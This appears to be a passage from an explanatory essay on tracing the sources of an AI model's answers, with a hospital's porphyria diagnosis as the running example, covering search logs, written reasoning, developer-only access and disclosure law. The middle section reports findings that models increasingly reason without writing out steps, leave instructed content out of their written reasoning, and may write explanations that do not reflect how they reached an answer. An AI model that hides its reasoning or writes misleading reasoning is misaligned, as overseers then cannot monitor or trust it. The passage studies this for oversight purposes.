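Many current models can search the web while they answer a question. If the hospital's model had looked up the symptoms and found a page on porphyria, no experiment on its training data would reveal the source. This kind of source is the easiest to check, because the software can record every search and page. The hospital can also switch the search off and ask again. If the model still gives the diagnosis, it didn't need the page. Otherwise, someone has to read the page to see whether it named the disorder or only supplied a fact that the model reasoned from.

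The model's written reasoning is another source of evidence that takes little compute to collect, as it was for the unit distance proof and Aletheia's solutions. But in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested before could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out of their written reasoning content that researchers told them to omit, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands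 of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text in pretraining. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write.

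An immediate answer used to be reasonable, if weak, evidence that a model had recalled it. Now, if the hospital's model names porphyria at once, it may have reasoned through several steps without writing them down. The model may also write a page of careful biochemistry to explain a diagnosis it already remembered. The hospital can still use written reasoning to find possible sources, such as a textbook the model mentions, but it should test them by other means.

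### Who can run the tests

Usually only the developer has the training data, saved checkpoints and processors needed to trace an answer. A hospital that uses a model through a company's website has none of these. It can ask the model questions, turn off its search tool and look for published sources, but it can't check whether a source it finds was in the training data.

Some developers, such as those of Llama and Qwen, publish their models' final parameters. With these, an outsider can fine-tune the model, try unlearning, or compute the gradient of a suspected chapter. But Quirke and colleagues point out that methods such as MAGIC and SOURCE also need checkpoints saved during training, so outsiders can use them only on fine-tuning they do themselves. Outsiders would also learn little from a high score for the chapter if they didn't know whether the model was trained on it.

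Fully open models, such as the OLMo family, come with their training data as well, so much of the work on tracing answers to pretraining text uses them. They are much weaker than the best commercial models. Outsiders can use them to test how well the methods work, but can't apply the methods to the models behind most of the claimed discoveries.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish only a high-level summary of their training datasets. They must disclose whether they used synthetic data, so the hospital would know that a teacher model might be involved. They don't have to list individual documents, so the hospital would have to ask the developer to search the data to find out whether it included the porphyria chapter.
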